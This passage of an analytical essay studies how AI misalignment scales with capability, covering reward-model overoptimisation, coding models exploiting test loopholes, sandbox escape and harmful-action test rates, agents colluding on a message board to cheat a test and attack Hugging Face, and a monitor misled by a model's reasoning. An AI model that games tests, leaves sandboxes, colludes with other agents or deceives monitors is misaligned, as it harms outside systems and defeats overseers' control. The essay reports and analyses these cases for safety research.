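| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 29 per cent |
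| 10,000 | 0.81 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 21 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 4.38 | 3.77 | 14 per cent |

The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, which here is 2 and corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The peak score is *α*²/4*β*, which here is 1. With more than about 24 million answers, the one with the highest proxy score is worse on average than one picked at random.

With ten answers, the gold score has risen by 0.83 standard deviations, and the only visible harm is that the proxy has missed nearly half of the possible gain. The share it captures falls from the start, well before the gold score itself does. When a proxy's errors are normally distributed noise, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law, this share stays constant however hard we optimise. A share that falls under light optimisation is therefore a warning that the gold score may fall later, but not proof that it will.

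The gold scores of individual answers change less regularly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked answer among a hundred was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

### How much the early part of a curve reveals

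Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a divergence of about 6. They then tested it by sampling up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Because *α* and *β* also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get with larger or smaller proxies.

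This worked because they had the right formula. In the invented example, exact scores for two answers and for ten are enough to calculate the whole curve. But if the score for ten answers is 5 per cent too high, the calculated peak moves from 147 answers to about 930. Someone who expects the gold score to keep rising in proportion to *d* would predict 1.71 at 1,000 answers, where the formula gives 0.95. Gao and colleagues also found that replacing ln *d* with ln(1 + *d*) in the reinforcement learning formula made its extrapolations substantially worse.

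The shape seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But the true score doesn't always rise at first. In some experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy was so poor that selecting by it lowered the true score from the start. The problem was worse when the proxy was trained on fewer or noisier comparisons.

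Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the proxy learns from *M* comparisons and the optimisation stops at a divergence of *K*, they prove for a simple model that the gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

They then repeated Gao's design using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each proxy rose with √(ln *M*), as predicted, although ln *M* fitted the results almost as well.

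The rule implies that extra data helps very slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln *M*) by only 40 per cent. It also implies that developers should let *K* grow only as fast as ln *M*, because optimising harder than that goes beyond what the proxy has learned. In best-of-*n* sampling, *K* is close to ln *n* − 1, so twice as many comparisons justify choosing from about twice as many answers. If the analogy with humans holds, inherited desires are like a proxy that gets almost no new training data, because natural selection updates them much more slowly than technology adds options.

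So far, more power has meant optimising harder with the same chatbot. Gao and colleagues also compared chatbots of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and were surprised that the larger one exploited the proxy no more than the smaller. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and warned that their formulas might fail once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

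### When a stronger agent finds a new strategy

Nine months earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had found much less orderly behaviour. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, the response to COVID in a city modelled on Austin, insulin doses for a diabetic, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each reward and increased the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine rewards, larger agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

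In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small agents merged, slowing the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if the car merges, it and the 20 cars on the highway all travel at 20 metres a second and cover 10 kilometres in 500 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 can travel at 24 metres a second, which raises the average speed of all 21 cars to 22.9. But once the stopped car's journey has lasted more than about 36 minutes, the average journey is longer than if it had merged. A higher average speed means shorter journeys for nearly everything an unskilled driver might do, but this manoeuvre is a large exception.

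In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political backlash against restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low, but meant restricting people before they could see any reason for it. For the insulin agents, the proxy was the patient's risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Their true reward fell gradually with size, because larger agents reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall.

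In Riverraid, giving agents more power did no harm when the proxy rewarded them for surviving with as few shots as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them points in the real game. Their real score rose as a by-product, much as TekhneMakre thinks the human population did.

Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by the kind of mistake in them.

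| Mistake in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell with size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concerns, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of a concern, or one left out | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, taken in too few places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the theory. Optimising a goal was usually safe when its weights were slightly wrong, but usually unsafe when it measured the wrong thing. A goal that is safe with one kind of power may not be safe with another. Larger Riverraid agents still did well with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on that reward, the true score rose and then fell.

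The abrupt drops were hard to predict from the small agents' scores or from the correlation between proxy and true reward, which stayed positive in most cases even when larger agents were exploiting the difference between the two. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50. They concluded that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every failure.

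An engineer who asked what would maximise average speed might have predicted the stranded car without training anything, though no one could have predicted it from the record of small agents. TekhneMakre reasons from the goal in this way about human aims, while Cannell's rule of relying only on historical outcomes would have missed the danger. But someone who expected every faulty proxy to end badly as agents grew would have been wrong in four cases out of nine.

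### Cheating on programming tests

Since 2022, much of this research has moved to language models that write programs. Their reward usually depends on automatic tests, which a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how trainers measure success.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on incomplete tests with three deliberate loopholes, and measured real success with a complete set. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 per cent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 of training, then fell to 12 per cent.

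Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model at each stage. They showed it a solution and asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests someone could exploit. Its answers showed that it increasingly understood the loopholes before it cheated often, and they helped to forecast when cheating would take over and how bad it would get. When the researchers switched to rewarding real success, the model largely stopped cheating but could still explain the loopholes. It soon resumed cheating when the faulty reward returned.

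The farmer Cath, who raises children only while her farm needs them, would behave in the same way. Her record as a parent would look good until that need ended. The questions test the model's knowledge rather than its goals, though, since an honest engineer could explain the same loopholes. The answers predicted cheating here because the training rewarded it.

Cheating can also decline temporarily before it becomes established. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that tried to cheat in roughly the first ten steps of training and failed, went back to honest attempts until about step 25, and then cheated successfully. The same sequence appeared in five repeated runs of both models. Anyone who checked at step 20 would have concluded that the cheating had stopped on its own. The true score is also an inconsistent signal, since in *Countdown-Code* (2026) it levelled off in some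 models when cheating began and dropped in others.

However, predictions of timing have become surprisingly good. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled solutions cheat. How often a model cheated before training did not determine its onset, and some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach it. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and luck.

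Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that the model will solve it, cheat or do something else. The simulator learns from real training runs how each outcome changes those probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted when cheating would begin under eight ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model for each way of training were off by 24 per cent, because runs vary so much.

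This extrapolation from a weaker system to a stronger one worked, but the small and large models had the same problems and the same known loopholes. The simulator can forecast when a familiar trick will spread, but it has no category for tricks that nobody has seen.

### Conflicting trends with size

Two papers found less cheating in stronger or larger language models, although Pan and colleagues' simulations might suggest there should be more. *SpecBench* (2026) tested models on writing programs from long specifications. Almost all of them passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between the two was smaller, though even the strongest still had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, but the lowest rate was still 11.9 per cent.

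Part of this improvement probably comes from ability. A weak programmer whose code passes only the visible tests may not have known how to do better, and that part of the gap should shrink with skill. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation, because most of the five models it tested cheated more as the tasks got harder. A stronger model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it finds them easier. If so, the trend could disappear when people give it harder tasks.

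Trends can also reverse outside the range where researchers measured them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model further on its own answers. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the methods reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in no runs, and hacking increased on average.

Differences in training may matter more than size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. It notes that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while the closely related R1-Zero, which had gone through extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models scored well on the reward they could observe but worse on a hidden safety objective, and that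 reinforcement learning did not correct this.

### What a model could do and what it does

All these experiments need some way to separate lack of ability from a failure to pursue the target. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the difference directly. Let *P* be a model's average performance on a task, *P*₀ the performance of random actions, and *P*′ what an agent with the model's measured abilities would achieve by using them fully. Goal-directedness is then

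*G* = (*P* − *P*₀)/(*P*′ − *P*₀).

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. *P*′ corresponds to *E*′, the result the same person could achieve by aiming at fitness.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. To estimate *P*′, they first asked the model only to work out a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height and building them despite interruptions.

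With five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, the combined height of a random pair averages 15 centimetres and that of the best pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.2 but averages only 16.4. It then gains 1.4 centimetres over a random pair when its ability allows 2.2, so *G* is 1.4/2.2, or 64 per cent. The model falls 1.1 centimetres short of the best pair, 0.3 because of limited ability and 0.8 because of unused ability.

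Most of the eight models, which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had released by early 2025, did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate the blocks' heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in a similar order on every task.

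Improving a model's abilities can lower its score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when it had to plan and build them in one task. It therefore scored lower than the other models, because its *P*′ was higher than theirs but its *P* was not.

A low score doesn't show that a model has some other goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, which competes with careful measuring. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was careless on both would appear less able than it is, so its score would be too high.

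Later papers focus on the same difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that tests of what models tend to do often measure what they can do instead. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues against definitions based on behaviour, because in a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can look exactly like a mouse wandering about. In Everitt's formula, a goal entirely out of reach makes *P*′ equal to *P*₀, so *G* becomes zero divided by zero. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also tests whether a model's internal activity contains information about the goal. These tests matter most for goals a model can't yet reach, because forecasts about greater power concern those goals.

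### Systematic and random errors

A powerful system that fails in a different way each time is dangerous, but it is not pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect as models improve. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors using a standard identity from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

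Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, the random part of models' errors grew the longer they reasoned or acted. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, a smaller share of larger models' errors was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share tended to grow with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it consistently.

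The random share of a model's error can grow even while both the random and systematic parts shrink, so this result may not reassure anyone who fears that skills will outrun alignment. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.04 and 0.08. Total error falls from 0.50 to 0.12, but the random share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong contributor RobertM, objects that a system with tiny errors of both kinds could count as very incoherent and still be extremely effective. RobertM also argues that the small networks' bias reflects a lack of ability and is no evidence about their aims, and notes that another model family, Gemma 3, became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions.

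In a comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the accompanying blog post was sloppy but defended the method. The author expects measured trends in the kinds of error AI systems make to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Cannell and TekhneMakre disagree about much the same thing.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them, doesn't establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question and found that the long ones were more incoherent. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, but a model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong.

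The choice of tasks matters more than any of this for the forecast about proxies. Hägele and colleagues used questions with clear right answers, and believe that the training objective contained no meaningful mistake. They warn that if the objective is badly chosen, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but doesn't reduce bias, just as a large population can't average out a preference that most people share.

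### Which divergences weaker systems revealed

In both successful forecasts, the weaker system already had access to the kind of option that did the damage, so its record contained information about how things would go wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted what would happen when a proxy was used to choose from more answers of the same kind, and Deng and colleagues predicted when a known trick would spread. Both groups still needed a model of the process, because a straight line through the early scores would have kept rising.

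Forecasts would have failed where only stronger agents found a strategy, as on the slip road, or where an effect changed direction beyond the tested sizes. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, since small agents that always merge provide no information about agents that don't. Investigating the goal was more useful, whether researchers examined the reward function or questioned the model itself, but this only suggested what might go wrong, not the level of power at which it would happen.

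A similar distinction applies to predictions about people. Past behaviour is a reasonable guide to familiar choices, such as how many children people will have as incomes rise and contraception improves, but a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, such as whether parents would replace their children's DNA.

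## Successive AI models and the limits of the human comparison

Human desires are evidence about AI only if training a neural network resembles natural selection in the respects that left people with little interest in fitness. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in the comments under So8res's post that it doesn't. He said that selection can change only the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that a person's values then form over a lifetime of learning that selection can't adjust. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by reshaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

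Early humans also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), so selection could never favour brains whose rewards led people to value it. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if rewards that made people care about food and kin also made them care about IGF once biologists had defined it. AI training differs on both counts. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, which will presumably have a concept of human values before training ends. Alex Flint described the difference using a chain from blueprint to agent to behaviour, in which selection edits the blueprint and training edits the agent.

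James Payor, another commenter, replied that training has no separate module of values to adjust. Like natural selection, it keeps whichever small changes improve results, so it should also build up tangled mechanisms that later training won't simplify. As possible evidence, he said that language models are hard to retrain to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage, though they apparently learn this easily if developers include it from the start. Payor also thought that early humans did have some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their family, and said he holds some of these values himself.

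Pope accepted that early people had ideas related to inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and noted that people today are more likely to value those ideas than IGF itself, as his account predicts. He added that differences in IGF take so long to appear that rewards during a lifetime could hardly track them.

Pope's point about concepts is strong, because a model trained on human writing has plenty of material from which to learn what people value. But a model can learn a concept without adopting it as a goal. The programming model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment could explain the loopholes in its tests, and it exploited them for as long as training rewarded that. Developers can adjust the network directly, but they also have to rely on a reward that stands in for what they want.

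### Fresh brains and a very fast inner loop

Pope developed the argument in a 2023 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He objects to the common description of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one, because nobody alive today was trained in the Pleistocene. Each brain, he argues, starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. We should expect them to behave differently, and the difference is little evidence of how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

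He is right about most of the difference between a Pleistocene forager and a modern city dweller, but some changes happened within a lifetime. Women who had grown up before 1960 took the contraceptive pill when it went on sale. Like a trained system given a new option, they responded to it without being retrained. But their upbringing had never rewarded them for fitness as such, so taking the pill wasn't a failure by the standard of what they had been trained to do.

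Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Nearly all of this learning used to be lost at death. Once culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. In one method of nested training that Pope cites, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same results with almost none of the inner process.

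Pope therefore compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes exploded, but the only lesson for other manufacturers is not to use landmines. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for example by contributing to AI research, but he would study that process directly instead of inferring its course from human history.

The comparison with the car company depends on knowing why human abilities took off, and we are less sure of that than of why landmines explode. Other animals also pass on some learning through imitation and teaching, so their knowledge was never entirely lost at death. Fire, language and cooperation may each have mattered as much as better ways of passing on knowledge. Without knowing which change was decisive, we can't be sure that nothing like it will happen in AI. Pope's argument about values is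 stronger than his argument about the speed of progress, because hardly anyone disputes that early humans had no concept of IGF.

### From one example to a probability

Kaj Sotala separates two claims that people draw from the human case. He accepts the weak claim, that an AI system's behaviour may shift when it leaves familiar conditions and that we have little data on how much. He rejects the strong claim that history shows AI will by default shift catastrophically. Modern people still like most of what their ancestors liked. A tribal warrior would find human rights puzzling, but we can read Homer and understand what the characters want.

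A commenter answered that people's actions can change a great deal even if their desires stay the same. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death had always existed, yet they suddenly led people to eradicate smallpox once the means were available. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood that project and might have cheered it. Both are right, but whether an observer would understand a motive is a poor test of its safety, since a Bronze Age ruler could understand a rival's wish for his land and still be threatened by it.

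Steven Byrnes broke the question down further in the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Let *X* be what a learning process rewards. He considers four claims:

1. The trained system will not necessarily want *X*.
2. The trained system cannot possibly want *X*.
3. If nobody makes a particular effort to ensure alignment, the probability that the system catastrophically fails to achieve *X* is some number, which the reader has to fill in.
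4. If the system wants some *Y* that isn't exactly *X* but correlates with it, the system will end up achieving a lot of *X*.

Byrnes expected everyone to accept the claim that a system might not want *X* and to reject the claim that it can't want *X*. Most people have never heard of IGF, but with so many people in the world, somebody probably tries to maximise it. Cannell objected even to the first claim, because he thinks animals and people do want reproductive success as far as their minds allow.

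The real disagreement is about the missing number. Byrnes understood Soares to put it at perhaps 90 per cent or more for advanced AI. Byrnes refused to give a general figure, because it depends on the learning algorithm, but guessed about 50 per cent for the kind he expects developers to use. He says humans today are clearly doing better than a catastrophic failure, and the future is undecided. He doesn't think we could infer much about the number for AI from either outcome, because the algorithms are too different.

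Byrnes says that whether wanting *Y* is good enough depends on the pair. He can think of cases where it might be, but he is sure that in many others it fails spectacularly once a system can invent technologies and reshape the world.

The human case therefore supports Sotala's weak claim, but we can't use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because it is a single species produced by an unusual kind of learning process, and the two sides disagree about whether to count it as a failure.

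In his 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes replaced evolution with a fictional designer, an immortal demigod named Ev. Ev designs the innate drives and learning abilities of the first humans, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. The humans keep changing their own circumstances by inventing new options, choosing between them, and building on the results. By the time Ev returns, they have condoms and video games. This scenario fits AI better than natural selection does because Ev, like a developer, has intentions, and her creatures learn within their lifetimes.

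The story also shows where optimists and pessimists disagree. Optimists argue that it is easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI could likewise learn preferences about things well beyond its abilities. Pessimists such as Soares answer that nothing corrects bad goals the way experience corrects false beliefs. Byrnes thinks much depends on supervision. Ev never checked on her humans, but developers can test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. Byrnes still remained mostly pessimistic because he expected developers to build systems that learn and act for long periods without such checks.

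### Many slightly aligned agents

Cannell is more hopeful partly because he expects power to be spread over many AI systems. In the comments under his dialogue with TekhneMakre, he argued that if these systems are even slightly aligned with humanity on average, their combined goals approach full alignment as their number grows. He expects each system's private aims to be mostly about its own power, so they conflict with those of the others and cancel out.

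Suppose that every agent puts a weight *w* on human interests and √(1 − *w*²) on private aims of its own, and that the world follows the average of *N* agents' goals. If private aims have a correlation of *ρ* from one agent to another, the correlation between the average goal and human interests is

*w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*²)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)).

With *w* = 0.1, each agent alone is almost completely misaligned.

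| Number of agents | Private aims unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | Slightly related (*ρ* = 0.01) | Moderately related (*ρ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Cannell's conclusion follows if the agents' aims are unrelated. But if those aims have a correlation of even 0.01, the average can't get much above 0.71, however many agents there are. The calculation also assumes that the agents share power equally and compromise.

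Cannell allows an exception for a single AI that suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to a medieval person with magical powers. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent probability that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on IGF. That leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance of failure, which he counts as a high risk of doom.

Shared errors are a more ordinary problem, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. One relevant incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings in a post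 of the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack itself.

These agents had the same kind of task, pursued the same score and helped one another get it, so their efforts did not cancel out. The message board also let them keep what agents in earlier runs had learned, which is a small version of the cultural transmission in Pope's account of human history.

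Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one incident, four separate runs of the same model mistook the same real company for the fictional one in the exercise. The runs had identical instructions, which may partly explain the repeated mistake, since different models given those instructions might have made it too.

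Anthropic replayed moments from these incidents with other models, and the models' reactions varied widely. In replays starting after Claude Mythos 5 had committed itself to a harmful plan, Mythos 5 held back from the next step about 23 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 always held back. At a decision point from another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85 per cent of the time. A mixture of models could therefore provide some of the diversity that Cannell's argument depends on, unlike thousands of copies of the most popular model.

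### The same tests on successive models

After the incidents, Anthropic built tests that simulate parts of them and ran the tests on eight Claude models. One is a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, scored by counting the runs in which a model takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The other gives models programming and data tasks that they can't finish without crossing the boundary of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them.

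| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 31 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Mythos 5 | 82 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 per cent | 0 per cent |

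Neither column supports a simple rule that more capable models behave better or worse. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took harmful actions in the hacking exercise more often than Opus 4.6 did. In the sandbox test, the rate fell with each new model in every line, but in the hacking exercise it rose and then fell in the Opus line.

Extrapolating from the early Opus models would have given mixed results. The first three sandbox rates fall by about ten points per model, which suggests roughly 25 per cent for Opus 5, and the actual rate was even lower. The first three rates in the hacking exercise suggest a further rise, but the rate fell. Neither series gave any reason to expect the 82 per cent for Mythos 5.

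Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It ran 12 scenarios five times each and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most models from Claude 4 onwards averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 below 2. Scores have fallen overall, despite the large rise from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

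Part of the contrast between Mythos 5 and the newest models may come from how Anthropic designed the tests. It based them on past incidents, the worst of which involved Mythos 5, and chose scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other existing models reasoned in a biased way. A test built around one model's known faults will tend to make that model look unusually bad. The newer models may have faults that no incident has yet exposed.

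Training seems to matter more than capability. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face and made the steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight released models carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic suspects that exploitable rewards also explain many of the differences between its released models, but it has not found a definite cause.

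Outside evaluators have fewer figures that are comparable across models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded, partly from an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. By the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of further incidents at all the major AI companies. The increase doesn't show whether models had become less aligned, because companies were also giving them longer tasks and more freedom, and investigators were looking harder.

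### What a count of bad acts can miss

The rate of serious incidents depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs with serious incidents, or one in 23,500. In August it identified a seventh run, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same seven runs but no others as severe, or one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many runs in which a model had little opportunity to do such harm. The rate among models that have the opportunity is the relevant one for predicting what more powerful models will do.

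Simulated tests have the opposite problem, since they create opportunities that models can recognise as artificial. In every run of the hacking exercise where a model did severe harm, the model had correctly described something about the situation as fake. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far the rates apply to real situations. Its automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates.

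A count also doesn't show why a model acted. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems, but they reacted differently in replays where researchers altered the evidence and let them continue. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, and evidence that the company was real hardly changed this. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation, but making the outside world look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

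These experiments resemble the tests that would distinguish between the three farmers with identical records. Changing one condition at a time shows what the behaviour depends on, and therefore when it is likely to recur. Clear rules about permission should prevent most repetitions of the Opus 4.7 incident, but they might be less effective with a model that generates reasons why the rules don't apply.

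A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors that count its misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, based on a Claude model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because it accepted the explanation that nothing was real. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor had made the same error as the model it was checking, so adding more monitors of the same kind would not have helped much.

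None of these tests measures how much of the attainable benefit a model achieves, which is the measure that matters most to this debate. A count of violations would give a couple with two children a perfect score, although a fitness maximiser in their place might have had eight. An AI system could similarly break no rules and still do far less for people than it could. In a hypothetical test of a thousand tasks, a count of violations would rank a model that commits none and achieves 40 per cent of the attainable benefit above one that commits a single minor violation and achieves 95 per cent.

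Some shortfalls can be detected. During training, Anthropic's classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 1.7 to 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's attempts at tasks. In about 19 per cent of the flagged attempts, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of all attempts, the model had invented an excuse to give up. Such an excuse harms nobody directly, but it leaves the task undone. Researchers could detect this because the model wrote down its reasoning and they could judge whether the task was possible. A shortfall is harder to detect when a model finds a mediocre solution to a problem that no human knows how to solve, because nobody knows how good a solution was possible.

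### Correction between generations

Developers can change a model in response to what they find far faster than natural selection can change humans, because selection needs a generation for each step. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic found that more alignment training lowers this score even in scenarios the training did not include. Most of the improvement across models came before the company was tracking biased reasoning closely, so it was a side effect of other changes.

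A simple model shows how much the speed of correction matters. Suppose that each new generation of AI adds *a* units of misalignment, and that developers remove a fraction *c* of whatever was there before. Misalignment then changes from *m* to

(1 − *c*)*m* + *a*,

and eventually settles at *a*/*c*. If *a* is 10 and developers remove half each time, it settles at 20. If they remove 1 per cent, it climbs towards 1,000, and if they remove nothing it grows without limit. Human desires are near the slow end of this range.

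In the model, faults that nobody detects also accumulate. If developers never notice a fifth of the new misalignment, the part they do notice levels off at 16 units, while the hidden part grows by 2 units with every generation. After 50 generations the hidden part has reached 100 units, although the measured part has been flat for most of that time.

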